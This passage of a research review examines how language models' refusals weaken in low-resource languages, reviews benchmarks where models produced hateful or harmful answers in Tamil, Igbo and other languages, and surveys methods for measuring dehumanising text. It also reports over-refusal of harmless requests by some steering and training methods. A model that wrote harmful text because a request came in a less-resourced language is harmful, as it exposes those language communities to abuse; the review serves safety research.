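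The weak results may have a mundane explanation. Ivanova followed the method of Wang and colleagues, which discards harmful requests that the model seems unlikely to refuse. In Tajik, that could leave few examples to estimate a direction from. The Bashkir and Tajik signals also aligned best with English at different layers from the one she used, later for Bashkir and earlier for Tajik, so the signal may exist at those layers instead. She checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, which left her least confident about Bashkir.

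Wang and colleagues, Ivanova, and Aziz and colleagues all found that a direction from English or other high-resource languages influences refusal in low-resource ones. Their dispute over universality is limited to directions learned in the low-resource languages themselves. The repair that Aziz and colleagues propose doesn't need those directions. When they had only a few examples in a language, the high-resource direction usually classified requests better than one estimated from the examples.

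Weak recognition may still be a problem in Bashkir and Tajik. Their silhouette scores were 0.05 and 0.07, compared with 0.17 for Belarusian and 0.36 for English. Ivanova does not report an AUC, which could still be high because clusters can overlap in most dimensions and separate along one. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, found both kinds of failure. In most cases, the models detected the harm but the refusal signal was too weak. In others, the separation between harmful and harmless requests fell towards chance, leaving little signal to strengthen.

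Swahili shows why a language's resource tier is a poor guide to which failure to expect. It was the best case for Oppong and colleagues, at least in Llama, but in all three models in *Minionese* it had much weaker separation than other languages in its tier. Part of the confusion is that Swahili's tier depends on the measure used. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) classes it as mid-resource because it has more curated datasets than Hausa, though its share of Common Crawl puts both languages in the bottom tier.

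All of this evidence comes from open models, because the methods require access to activations, and most of these models are small. The balance between weak recognition and weak signal could be quite different in the largest commercial models.

### Recalibrating the signal

If the signal is present but shifted, a developer might repair refusal without retraining the model. Aziz and colleagues built a small classifier that uses the model's activations to label requests as harmful or harmless. It uses ten directions derived from the high-resource languages, with a threshold set from a handful of examples in the target language. The method then strengthens the harmfulness direction for requests labelled harmful, which makes the model more likely to refuse, and suppresses it for those labelled harmless to prevent needless refusals.

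The measure of success was selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, the new method averaged 54.5 points across the six low-resource languages. Two earlier methods, CAST and AdaSteer, averaged 33.6 and 6.8 with the same examples. AdaSteer scored low because it made the models refuse more than half of the harmless requests.

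Unmodified models had a selectivity of about 34. CAST did not improve on this on average, while the new method raised it by about 20 points. Selectivity in high-resource languages is about 87, so the new method closed well under half of the gap.

The improvement varied by model. Gemma rose from 60 to 80, Qwen from 15 to 42 and Llama from 27 to 42. Without any examples in the target language, Gemma and Qwen still made most of their gains, but Llama fell from 27 to 19.

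The remaining failures also differed between models. In Gemma, the classifier had labelled 94% of the harmful requests that still got through as harmless, so a better classifier would help. In Qwen, it had labelled 68% of them correctly, but strengthening the direction still did not produce a refusal. The extreme case was Amharic, where the classifier caught 84% of harmful requests, but Qwen failed to refuse more than half of all harmful requests even after the direction had been strengthened. Some of those answers may have been gibberish, and strengthening the direction can't make a model refuse in a language it can't write.

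Aziz and colleagues also checked whether the method harmed the models' general ability, using a multiple-choice knowledge test in four of the languages. Scores barely moved, but most were within a few points of the 25% expected from guessing among four options, both before and after, which left little room for any damage to show.

On the Indonesian test set IndoSafety, Aziz and colleagues found that the classifiers did worst on indirectly worded requests, such as those involving privacy, misleading information or excessive reliance on chatbots. Indirect requests are the most relevant to dehumanising language, because a request for a civil paragraph about why some group is childish or cold is also indirect. The classifiers might score it low even in English, in which case recalibration would help little.

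### Training in other languages

English safety training carries over to other languages to some extent. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) showed that training a model on English comparisons between toxic and non-toxic text also reduced toxicity in other languages, without any examples in them. It worked better for languages whose sentences the model represented much like their English translations, so it probably works worst in the languages the model knows least. The study could not check this because its automatic toxicity scorer covered only high- and medium-resource languages.

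Training directly in a low-resource language can give disappointing results, as the Hausa experiment by Lemofouet and colleagues shows. They trained Qwen2.5-7B either on 3,000 human-corrected examples or on those plus 7,000 uncorrected machine translations. One training method taught the model only to imitate good refusals, while the other added a second stage in which it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Google's Gemini model scored the results, shown here out of 100.

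| Training in Hausa | Harmless requests refused | Helpfulness | Fluency of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 25.6 | 2.1 |
| Imitation, 3,000 examples | 40.5 | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| Imitation, 10,000 examples | 24.5 | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| Imitation and pairs, 3,000 | 11.0 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| Imitation and pairs, 10,000 | 11.0 | 23.5 | 3.6 |

The table has no column for harmful requests because every version, including the untrained model, was scored as refusing 100% of them. The untrained model got this score because it failed to write usable Hausa. Gemini rated 96% of that model's supposed refusals as low quality, and the model often did not engage with the request at all. The judge that Aziz and colleagues used counted garbled answers as non-refusals, which helps explain why the same model looks so unsafe in Amharic and so safe in Hausa.

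Imitation training made the refusals more fluent but also made the model refuse far more harmless requests. Lemofouet and colleagues credit the paired answers with teaching the model when to refuse. But the models trained on pairs scored almost the same as the untrained one on every measure in the table, so the second stage may only have undone the first. The experiment also could not have shown that any version became safer, because the untrained model already refused every harmful request.

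Better data may help. *AfriGuard* (2026) supplies safe and unsafe prompts in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. Its makers started from written scenarios and had people check the material along the way. Lemofouet and colleagues report that training on this dataset can improve safety, depending on the model and the procedure. But a model learns from such a dataset only the harms it includes. The Hausa training data had categories for insults and discrimination but none for dehumanisation, so a model could learn to refuse everything in those categories and still write politely that some group of people is less than fully human.

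## Whether weaker refusal produces more dehumanising text

Small models refuse far fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages, as Aziz and colleagues found. It is tempting to conclude that they must also write more dehumanising text in those languages. But a model that doesn't refuse may still misread the request, answer in gibberish or write something mild. The chance of a dehumanising answer is roughly the product of three probabilities:

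P(dehumanising answer) = P(U) × P(A | U) × P(D | U, A)

U means the model understands the request, A means it answers instead of refusing, and D means its answer dehumanises people. The vertical bar means "given that", so P(A | U) is the chance that the model answers a request it has understood.

In a low-resource language, a model may understand fewer requests, which reduces the amount of dehumanising text it produces, but also refuse fewer of those it understands, which increases it. The figures below are invented and cover blunt requests for dehumanising text.

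| | Understands, P(U) | Answers, P(A given U) | Dehumanises, P(D given U and A) | Dehumanising answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98% | 10% | 50% | 4.9% |
| Low-resource language, weak model | 15% | 60% | 50% | 4.5% |
| Low-resource language, better model | 90% | 60% | 50% | 27.0% |

The weak model has lost most of its refusals in the low-resource language, yet it produces slightly less dehumanising text than in English because it understands so few requests. The better model refuses just as rarely and produces six times as much. (The formula ignores models that dehumanise people by accident after misunderstanding a request.)

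Real models show both patterns. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of GPT-4 that Shen and colleagues published in 2024. Harmful answers rose from 1% in English to 35% in low-resource languages such as Hausa and Javanese. GPT-4's success at following instructions fell by about 20 points, to about 80%, which did little to offset the weaker refusals.

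In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), a study of requests for misinformation, GPT-4o complied nearly every time in Urdu but less often in Igbo, even though Igbo has much less digital text. The study's tentative explanation is that GPT-4o tends to refuse when its knowledge is poor.

*Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (2026) compared three popular models in 12 languages and found better comprehension in several Romance languages than in English.

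### Hateful posts in Singapore's languages

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have scored dehumanisation itself in models' answers across languages. The claim that weaker refusal produces more of it is an inference from studies of hate, toxicity and general harm. Lucas and colleagues, for example, list dehumanising language among toxic outputs but don't measure it. Measuring hate is an imperfect substitute for measuring dehumanisation. Some hateful text doesn't dehumanise anyone and, as Assenmacher and colleagues note, standard classifiers tend to miss polite dehumanisation.

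The closest evidence comes from *Toxicity Red-Teaming* by Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025). Their benchmark, SGToxicGuard, covers English, Chinese, Malay, Tamil and Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore. In one task, they gave six models hateful statements about social groups and asked them to turn each one into a social-media post. Each language had between 1,581 and 2,563 statements. The table shows the percentage of posts that the judge, GPT-4o mini, labelled hateful.

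| Model | English | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION | 10.2 | 17.6 | 23.3 | 28.2 | 33.8 |
| SeaLLM | 9.4 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 39.0 | 36.5 |
| Mistral | 11.9 | 57.1 | 53.5 | 49.5 | 60.1 |
| Qwen | 0.1 | 36.3 | 4.6 | 9.0 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1 | 33.2 | 54.3 | 75.3 | 69.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.5 | 32.2 | 15.0 | 15.6 | 45.0 |

Every model wrote hateful posts more often in each of the other languages than in English. GPT-4o mini, the only commercial model, went from 1.5% in English to 45.0% in Tamil, so its English rate was almost useless for predicting its Tamil rate on this task. SEA-LION and SeaLLM were tuned for Southeast Asian languages, with uneven results. Across the four languages other than English, SEA-LION averaged 26% and SeaLLM 44%, compared with 22% for Qwen and 27% for GPT-4o mini, which are both general-purpose models.

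The clearest divide in the test by Hu and colleagues is between standard English and the other languages and varieties tested. They conclude that hateful output correlates strongly with low-resource languages, but their figures only partly support this. Chinese is a high-resource language, yet its average over the six models is 36%, about the same as Malay at 35%, and Llama-3.1 did worst in Chinese. Singlish, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, averages 43%, close to Tamil at 45%.

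The task also required little skill in the language, because each prompt already contained a hateful statement and a model could succeed by repeating it. Qwen did roughly this in the Malay and Tamil examples that Hu and colleagues published. Writing a dehumanising paragraph from scratch is harder, so weak language skills would probably lower the success rate more on that task.

The judge's mistakes can't explain the largest differences. On sentences with known labels, the judge, GPT-4o mini, was right 98.7% of the time in English and 93.3% in Tamil, so it made far too few errors to turn 1.5% into 45%. It may have done worse on the posts because they were meant to sound acceptable to readers. It agreed with human checkers on about 93% of 400 answers, but Hu and colleagues don't break that figure down by language.

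The wording of the prompt is a bigger source of uncertainty. When Hu and colleagues added two sample hateful posts to the prompt, four of the 24 non-English rates fell below the English rate for the same model. SEA-LION's rate dropped to 4.3% in Malay and 11.8% in Chinese, against 13.8% in English. GPT-4o mini's rate dropped to 0.4% in Singlish and 0% in Chinese, against 2.6% in English.

The rates varied even more with other numbers of samples. Llama-3.1's English rate was 33% with no samples, 1% with one, 51% with two and 1% with three. Mistral's Tamil rate was 60% with none or two and zero with one, three or five, which looks more like a technical fault than better refusal. Hu and colleagues write that the extra settings did not substantially change the pattern, which is hard to reconcile with these results. No single rate in the table is therefore very reliable. But in every setting,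 GPT-4o mini's rate was much higher in Tamil (39% to 50%) than in English (at most 12%).

On an easier task, in which the models replied to a hateful remark and were given no samples, hateful replies were rare in both languages. SEA-LION's replies were hateful 0.3% of the time in English and 0.1% in Tamil, and GPT-4o mini's 0% in English and 0.4% in Tamil. A tester who used only this task would have had no reason to suspect the gap that appeared when the same models wrote posts.

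Models can also write hateful text in other languages of the region. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) used language models to generate 19,802 test sentences for hate-speech detectors in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Some were unnatural, and safety guardrails blocked some hateful content.

### Toxic continuations in 17 languages

An older benchmark measured what models write when nobody has asked them for anything harmful. In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) cut web documents in half and had models continue each first half ten times. Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rated the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. The table gives the average score for four of the six multilingual models that the paper compared by language tier.

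| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.197 | 0.207 | 0.216 |
| Aya 101 | 0.179 | 0.203 | 0.212 |
| bloomz, 7.1 billion parameters | 0.182 | 0.169 | 0.222 |
| bloomz, 560 million parameters | 0.142 | 0.157 | 0.163 |

All six models scored higher for toxicity in the low-resource tier than in the high-resource one, but only by 0.02 to 0.05. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of prompts with at least one clearly toxic continuation barely changed, from 26.4% to 27.1%. Jain and colleagues left out languages with very little text because no toxicity detector existed for them, so the low-resource tier includes no language comparable to Amharic or Khmer.

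Differences this small could come from the scorer, Perspective API. If it rated equivalent text 0.02 higher in the low tier than in the high tier, that would account for GPT-3.5 Turbo's entire increase. This is plausible because Jain and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the tool is biased for German, and it uses a different kind of classifier for German and Portuguese. Jain and colleagues did not check its scores against human judgments, saying that there was too much text and that people often disagree about toxicity.

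The prompts also differed between languages. For nine languages, the source data had so few toxic web pages that Jain and colleagues had to translate toxic text from elsewhere.

The smallest bloomz model scores as the least toxic in the table, but its continuations averaged 96 characters, compared with 524 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Jain and colleagues suspect that its low scores reflect short, poor-quality writing. If so, its P(D | U, A) in the formula is low because of its limited writing ability.

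### Harmless answers from models that did not understand

Comprehension failures can make a model look safer in a low-resource language than in English. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (October 2026), Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy measured how often this happened. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help fulfil it. A model first decided whether to fetch the page. If it did, it read the page and wrote an answer, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer was harmful. In the main test, the pages were always in English.

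The table compares English requests with the average for requests in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. The harm rate covers only answers that models wrote after fetching the page.

| Models | Fetched the page, English | Fetched the page, lower-resource | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four open models, 3–14 billion parameters | 61.7% | 92.1% | 64.3% | 52.7% |
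| Two open models, 27–31 billion | 33.1% | 39.9% | 56.0% | 62.8% |
| Four commercial models | 39.1% | 70.9% | 46.5% | 60.7% |

The small models' harm rate fell by almost 12 points, while failures to produce a usable answer rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. Refusals stayed near 25% of all the answers GPT-4o scored, so better refusal does not explain the drop. Among the harmless answers, refusals made up 70.1% in English but only 23.3% in Lao and 43.6% in Swahili.

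In a separate test, Nawal and colleagues asked the small models to summarise in English the goal of each request. The models identified the goals of 99.2% of the English requests and between 10.0% and 48.4% of those in the four lower-resource languages. When a model had understood a request, its harm rate was about the same in those languages (71.0%) as in English (67.9%). On requests that it had not understood, the rate fell from 63.8% to 53.7%. These four harm rates exclude requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

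The harm rate on misunderstood requests was above 50%, probably because the fetched page already contained the harmful material and a model could pass it on without knowing what the user wanted. The small models wrote 71% of their answers to Igbo and Swahili requests in English, which is consistent with this explanation. A request for a dehumanising paragraph usually comes with no such page, so a model that misunderstood it would have nothing to copy. Misunderstanding could therefore reduce dehumanising text more than it reduced harm in this experiment.

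Llama-3.1-8B was the only one of the four small models whose harm rate rose, from 63.3% in English to an average of about 71% in the four languages. The other three models' rates fell, with the steepest proportional drop in Llama-3.2-3B, from 40.0% to about 22%.

The small models' overall decline also depends on counting only the requests for which they fetched the page. They fetched it much more often in the lower-resource languages, and declining to fetch is one way of refusing. Multiplying each model's fetch rate by its harm rate gives an estimate, which excludes answers given without fetching the page, of harmful answers to roughly 39% of all requests in English and 48% in the other four languages. Nawal and colleagues' own calculation shows a significant increase in Swahili and Haitian Creole. So even in the small models, comprehension failures only partly offset the loss of refusals.

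### Safety that depends on weak language skills

If the small models understood nearly every request in Igbo and their harm rate on understood requests stayed the same, their overall harm rate would rise towards 71%. A developer could therefore make a model more harmful by improving its Igbo, without weakening its safety tuning.

The larger models recovered between 60.1% and 94.7% of the goals in the lower-resource languages, and as groups they gave harmful answers more often in those languages than in English. The commercial models, all from 2025, were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. Sonnet showed the largest change in a single language, with its rate of harmful answers rising from 21.4% in English to 76.5% in Igbo. When the commercial models gave a harmless answer, it was usually a real refusal.

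Gemini answered a larger share of requests harmfully in Lao and Haitian Creole than in English, because it fetched the page for every request in those two languages but for only 39.5% in English. Among requests for which it fetched the page, its harm rate was lower in Lao and Haitian Creole, at below 50% compared with 73.5% in English.

Better comprehension does not necessarily lead to more harm. Gemma-4-31B fetched pages and gave harmful answers at about the same rates in the four lower-resource languages as in English. Its harm rate was already 77.2% in English, so the model isn't safe, but its results show that a gap between languages isn't inevitable. The groups differ in training and filtering as well as language ability, and Nawal and colleagues warn that their comparison can't separate these causes.

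A second experiment by Nawal and colleagues isolated refusal better. They translated the page but kept the request in English, so that misunderstanding the request could not explain any difference, and told the model to answer either in English or in the page's language. Among requests for which the commercial models fetched the page both times, 50.3% of answers were harmful when written in English and 57.4% when written in the page's language. About half of the answers that became harmful had been refusals in English. This is the most direct evidence that models can produce more harmful text when they refuse less.

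The increase in harm was 12.3 points in Chinese and Hindi but only 1.4 in Igbo and Swahili, where it could have been due to chance. GPT-4.1 became much less harmful in Swahili, which offset increases in the other three models. In the small models, harm fell by 13.3 points in Igbo and Swahili, mostly because of Qwen-2.5-3B. An audit classed 79.2% of the small models' harmless answers in those two languages as language-related deflections or unusable text.

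Native speakers checked GPT-4o's harm labels in English, Chinese and Hindi and gave the same score in 78% to 85% of cases. Nobody checked the labels this way in the four lower-resource languages, where Nawal and colleagues relied on machine translation and additional automated judges. A language model also classified the refusals and failures, without human validation. The large shift from refusals to failures in the small models is probably real, but the exact shares are less certain.

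### Ordinary requests

Most people never ask an assistant for hateful text. When someone asks for a short story, for example, there is normally nothing to refuse, so weaker refusal can't make the answer worse. Any dehumanising content in the story then depends on how the model describes people by default.

For the paper *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) collected about 650,000 stories from 23 recent models in ten languages. Each prompt specified one trait of the main character, such as religion or income, and the researchers recorded which other traits the models added. They counted an association when one trait made another at least twice as common as usual and the link passed a statistical test. People in Britain then rated how harmful the associations were.

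Every model produced between 20 and 45 associations that the raters considered harmful. For instance, twelve of the 23 models linked Jewish characters with finance. The number of harmful associations varied only modestly between languages and was highest in Italian and Dutch. It had no clear relationship to the amount of training text. This counts against the idea that models treat people worse in languages with little text, though none of the ten languages tested is as poorly resourced as Amharic or Yoruba. The British raters may also have missed stereotypes that a Hindi or Arabic speaker would recognise.

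The associations varied a good deal by language. For a given model, about half of the harmful ones appeared in at most two of the ten languages, so an English test would miss many of them. A link between rural characters and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages associated with developing countries. This resembles animalistic dehumanisation, which portrays people as uncultured, but a story about a villager who can't read does not in itself depict the villager as less than human.

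*Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata, 2025) reports that stereotyping grew sharply in lower-resource languages. The researchers had four older models, including GPT-4o, write debates in seven languages, including Swahili and Nigerian Pidgin. The models had to choose one of five population groups for a "modern" role and another for a "stereotyped" one. In debates about social and economic "backwardness", the models assigned Africans the stereotyped role up to 77% of the time.

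Backwardness is also close to animalistic dehumanisation, so this result is more relevant than most. But the task forced the models to choose a group to stereotype, so it can't show how often they would describe any group as backward in answer to an ordinary question. The disagreement with *StereoTales* could come from that forced choice, the older models or the inclusion of languages with less text. Running the story test in Swahili would help to distinguish these explanations.

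## How dehumanising language is measured in English

Most instruments for scoring dehumanisation are for English. The oldest are lists of words with numerical scores, and the newest are language models that classify texts. Researchers developed them on newspapers, speeches and social-media posts, which all differ from an assistant's answers.

### Word lists and word vectors

Mendelsohn and colleagues describe their 2020 study of the *New York Times* as the first computational work to focus on dehumanisation. They look for four signs of it in a writer's choice of words: negative evaluation of a group, denial of agency, moral disgust and association with vermin. Other researchers have since adapted this framework for Slovene.

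One measure of negative evaluation uses a lexicon in which people rated 20,000 English words for valence, from 0 (very unpleasant) to 1 (very pleasant). A program averages the ratings of the words in each paragraph that mentions the group. But the average doesn't show whom the writer dislikes. "A violently attacked B" contains unpleasant words, but the writer may sympathise with B. A second lexicon gives the writer's likely attitude to the subject and object of 900 verbs. For "attack", the subject scores −0.6 and the object 0.23. The program finds sentences in which the group is the subject or object of a listed verb and averages the group's scores.

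Measuring denial of agency also relies on verbs. Another lexicon marks whether each of nearly 2,000 verbs presents its subject as in control. For example, "search" implies high agency and "wait" implies low agency. The score is the share of high-agency verbs among all verbs that have the group as their subject.

Words for moral disgust are rare in a newspaper, so counting them would reveal little. Mendelsohn and colleagues instead trained a program called word2vec on the articles. It gives every word a vector, which is a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Averaging the vectors of "vermin", "rats", "cockroaches" and a few similar words gives a vermin vector. More than thirty words and stems, including "sin" and "pervert", give a disgust vector. The score is the cosine similarity between the vector of the group's name, g, and the vector of the concept,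 c:

cos(g, c) = (g · c) / (‖g‖ × ‖c‖)

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with "rats" at (5, 2) and "cockroaches" at (3, 4), and the two words were equally common. Their average is (4, 3), which has length 5. One name for a group is at (3, 4), which also has length 5, so its similarity to the vermin average is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A second name for the same group, at (4, −3), scores (4 × 4 − 3 × 3) / 25 = 0.28. Writers therefore use the first name in contexts much more like those of the vermin words. No particular value counts as dehumanising, so the scores are useful only for comparing names, groups or years.

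The framework can measure trends in large amounts of news but can't be used to score a single answer. Each name gets one vector per year, based on every article that used it, so an individual sentence has no vermin score. The verb measures also need a lot of text. In all of 2015, the *New York Times* had only 39 usable subject-verb-object combinations that included "homosexual".

Mendelsohn and colleagues acknowledged that the method can badly misread individual passages. A paragraph arguing that gay couples make less than ideal parents had a valence of 0.765, among the highest in the data, because it used words such as "love" and "ideal". The verb lexicon gave a positive score to a report that the US Constitution does not protect gay relationships, because the program ignored the "not". Sympathetic news can also look hostile. In 1999, the words closest to "gay" were unusually negative, probably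 because the newspaper was covering the murder of Matthew Shepard, a gay student killed the previous autumn. Even the valence ratings seem to contain prejudice. The raters gave "homosexual" 0.333 and "heterosexual" 0.561, so Mendelsohn and colleagues removed the names of LGBTQ groups before scoring paragraphs.

### Masked words and metaphors

A single vector for each word does not capture the sentence around it. *Computational analysis of 140 years of US political speeches* (Card, Chang and colleagues, 2022) used only the surrounding sentence to measure how far politicians talked about immigrants as if they were animals, cargo, disease, floods, machines or vermin.

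Card and colleagues' method replaces a mention of immigrants with a blank, as in "the tendency of ___ to flock together". BERT, a language model trained to guess missing words, then gives a probability for every word in its vocabulary. If it gave 3% to "birds", 2% to "sheep" and 1% to "cattle", and nothing to other animals, the sentence would have an animal score of 0.06. Card and colleagues compared the average scores for all mentions by Republicans and by Democrats, and found that Republicans had used significantly more of this language over the previous two decades.

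The method can detect a metaphor even when the speaker names no animal, as in a sentence about the "herding" of people into stockades. To check the method, three of the researchers read a sample of sentences and judged whether an animal word would plausibly fit the blank in each. Their judgments correlated well with the model's scores (r = 0.73), but the researchers agreed with one another only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

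But the BERT score doesn't show whether the speaker approves. A protest that soldiers had herded refugees onto trucks would probably get as high an animal score as a speech in favour of doing it. The method also doesn't cover implicit dehumanisation in which a speaker only denies a trait. In "The islanders are cold people", for example, BERT is unlikely to predict an animal or a machine in place of "islanders".

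A later method does score single texts. Mendelsohn and Budak (2025), in *When People are Floods*, had a language model list the metaphorical words in tweets about immigration and label what each one compared immigrants to. They divided the number of metaphors by ln(n + 1), where n is the number of words in the tweet, so one water metaphor in a six-word tweet gives 1 / ln(7) = 0.51. They then added the cosine similarity between the whole tweet and a set of typical sentences, such as "they flood in". This similarity score can detect a metaphor that no single word reveals.

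Even people find it difficult to decide what counts as a metaphor. About eight annotators judged each of 1,600 tweets, and their agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.32. Mendelsohn and Budak therefore compared their method's results with the share of annotators who saw a metaphor in each tweet. The most accurate version had an AUC of 0.75 when a tweet counted as metaphorical if at least 30% of annotators saw a metaphor, and 0.86 when the threshold was 90%. The method works better on metaphors that nearly everyone notices, which are also the ones developers are most likely to have trained an assistant to avoid.

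The instructions also affected the results. Before the typical sentences were included, adding definitions to the prompt raised GPT-4-Turbo's AUC from 0.64 to 0.70 but lowered Llama-3.1-70B's from 0.66 to 0.51, which is no better than guessing.

### Classifiers and their training data

Classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, and few such examples exist for dehumanisation. In *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language*, Engelmann, Trolle and Hardmeier (2024) collected 918 English passages from film subtitles and political forums. Two annotators labelled the passages, and their agreement was moderate, with an alpha of about 0.5. Both labelled only 55 passages as dehumanising, and 42% of those used animal metaphors.

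Engelmann and colleagues trained HateBERT, a version of BERT specialised in abusive language, on most of these passages. They report its precision, the share of flagged texts that really are dehumanising, and its recall, which is another name for sensitivity. The usual summary of the two is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

HateBERT found 55% of the dehumanising passages (its recall), and 65% of the passages it flagged were dehumanising (its precision), for an F1 of 0.59. A simpler program based on keywords and valence had a recall of 75% but a precision of only 24%, for an F1 of 0.36.

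The labels used to train such a classifier determine what it detects. Engelmann and colleagues counted strongly negative evaluation as dehumanisation, and their instructions to annotators included a sentence about hating a religious group. In Saffari and colleagues' data, the same sentence would probably count as derogation. Classifiers trained on the two datasets could therefore disagree about that sentence even if each reproduced its training labels perfectly.

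### Four language models on 906 dehumanising posts

A language model acting as judge needs no new training, and the tester can change the definition of dehumanisation by editing the prompt.

Saffari and colleagues ran the most detailed test of such judges in English. They used a dataset of about 41,000 entries that other researchers had designed to be hard for hate-speech detectors, 906 of which were labelled "dehumanisation". In a general test, they mixed these with 906 other entries, a little over half of which were not hateful. In a harder test, they mixed them with 906 hateful entries that had a different label, usually derogation.

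They tried three kinds of prompt. The first asked which groups the text dehumanised. The second added five examples and asked for a rating of "blatant", "subtle" or "none", and the third also required an explanation. For the last two, they scored the models twice, once counting only "blatant" as a positive answer and once counting "subtle" as well.

The table shows results, in per cent, for each model's most accurate setting in each test, followed by older methods. The row for flagging every post is a baseline calculated by simple arithmetic.

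| Instrument | Accuracy, general | F1, general | Accuracy, against other hate | F1, against other hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.60 | 85.82 | 78.42 | 80.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.68 | 71.34 | 68.43 | 68.29 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.44 | 73.28 | 58.09 | 66.70 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.28 | 58.61 | 50.28 | 64.03 |
| Moral disgust | 53.37 | 53.13 | 54.80 | 54.27 |
| Vermin metaphors | 53.53 | 52.38 | 55.08 | 53.85 |
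| Denial of agency | 48.23 | 18.01 | 49.39 | 18.34 |
| Negative evaluation | 50.39 | 5.47 | 49.83 | 5.41 |
| Flagging every post | 50.00 | 66.67 | 50.00 | 66.67 |

A program that flagged every post would get an F1 score of 66.67, so scores in the sixties are weaker than they look. In the harder test, only Claude scored clearly above 66.67. GPT-4.1 mini was right about half the time in every setting, which is no better than chance. In a separate task with six labels, its mistakes made more sense. For example, it labelled about a third of the dehumanising posts as derogation. A fault in the main experiment may therefore explain its chance-level results better than an inability to recognise comparisons of people to rats and insects.

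The four components of Mendelsohn and colleagues' framework did poorly at identifying dehumanising posts, which is unsurprising because they were meant for whole newspapers. When all four were required, they caught only three of the 906 dehumanising posts.

Claude's published scores imply that, in the general test, it caught about 93% of the dehumanising posts (sensitivity) and correctly passed 76% of the others (specificity). In the harder test, it caught 92% but passed only 65%, and it wrongly flagged 43% of the posts labelled as derogation. Some of these errors may come from the labels, because each hateful post is assigned only one type, even if it both insults and dehumanises a group.

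Without examples, Claude's accuracy in the harder test was 54.19%. Five examples raised this to 78.42%, but a different five raised it to only 71.47%. Counting "subtle" as a positive answer brought accuracy back down to 53.86%, because Claude then flagged about 90% of the other hateful posts. A tester would need the subtle category to detect implicit dehumanisation, but in this test it barely separated dehumanisation from hate in general.

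Errors also varied by target. Claude more often missed dehumanisation when the targets were lesbians or immigrants, and Mistral when they were refugees or South Asians. Both tended to wrongly flag posts about gay men, Chinese people and trans people, and Mistral did so much more often. The size of these differences is uncertain. Saffari and colleagues tested whether each group's error rate was above zero, which doesn't show that it differed from any other group's, and some groups had few posts (South Asians had 45). If the differences are real, an assistant could score well simply because it dehumanised groups whose dehumanisation the judge tends to miss.

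### A judge for 2.86 million posts

*Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman, 2026) used the open model Qwen3-14B to label posts from the 2024 US election on TikTok, Truth Social and Twitter/X. The two human annotators agreed on dehumanisation more than on any of the other five forms of hostility studied (Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.82). Qwen had a precision of 0.71, a recall of 0.91 and an F1 of 0.80 against the human labels.

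That is a good result for a model anyone can run, but the test had only 33 dehumanising items. Qwen found 30 of them, so its true recall could be anywhere from about 76% to 97%. The way Gerard and colleagues found the items also favours a high score. Dehumanising posts are rare, so they used GPT-5 to pick out likely examples for the annotators to check. Dehumanising posts that were too subtle for GPT-5 to detect were less likely to be included in the test, and Qwen might well have missed those too.

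The false alarm rate is equally hard to generalise. Qwen wrongly flagged 12 of the 67 negative test items, or 18%, yet on each platform it flagged less than 0.6% of all posts. Those items must have been much harder than ordinary posts, so the test doesn't show what share of the posts flagged on the platforms were really dehumanising.

### How an instrument can miss implicit forms

A low score from a classifier can be weak evidence that dehumanising language is rare, even in English. Saffari and colleagues tested an existing classifier trained to recognise eight kinds of uncivil language, including a "hostility" category meant to cover dehumanisation. Its recall was 3.42% and its precision 64.58%, which works out to 48 of 1,812 posts flagged, 31 of them correctly. Someone relying only on its output would estimate that 2.6% of the posts were dehumanising, when the true figure was 50%.

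Those posts were openly hateful, and many compared people to animals. Implicit dehumanisation is probably harder to detect, but there is much less evidence about it. Every dehumanising post in the test by Saffari and colleagues also had the label "hate", so Claude's sensitivity of 92% doesn't apply to civil text that denies a group warmth or self-control. Claude and Mistral also missed some fairly open comparisons. With two of the three prompts, they failed to flag a joke that dogs are smarter than members of a certain group. The English and German collection by Assenmacher and colleagues is unusual in labelling implicit cases separately.

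A judge can also miss implicit forms because its instructions leave them out. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, argue that testers should spell out a disputed concept before asking a model to measure it. The definition of hateful rhetoric that they had a language model draft limited dehumanisation to comparisons with "animals, disease, or existential threats", which leaves out the denial of traits such as warmth. Careful drafting by people may not be enough either, since an expert gave the lowest possible mark for clarity to two AI-written definitions and to a third that Agarwal and colleagues had adapted from a published coding manual.

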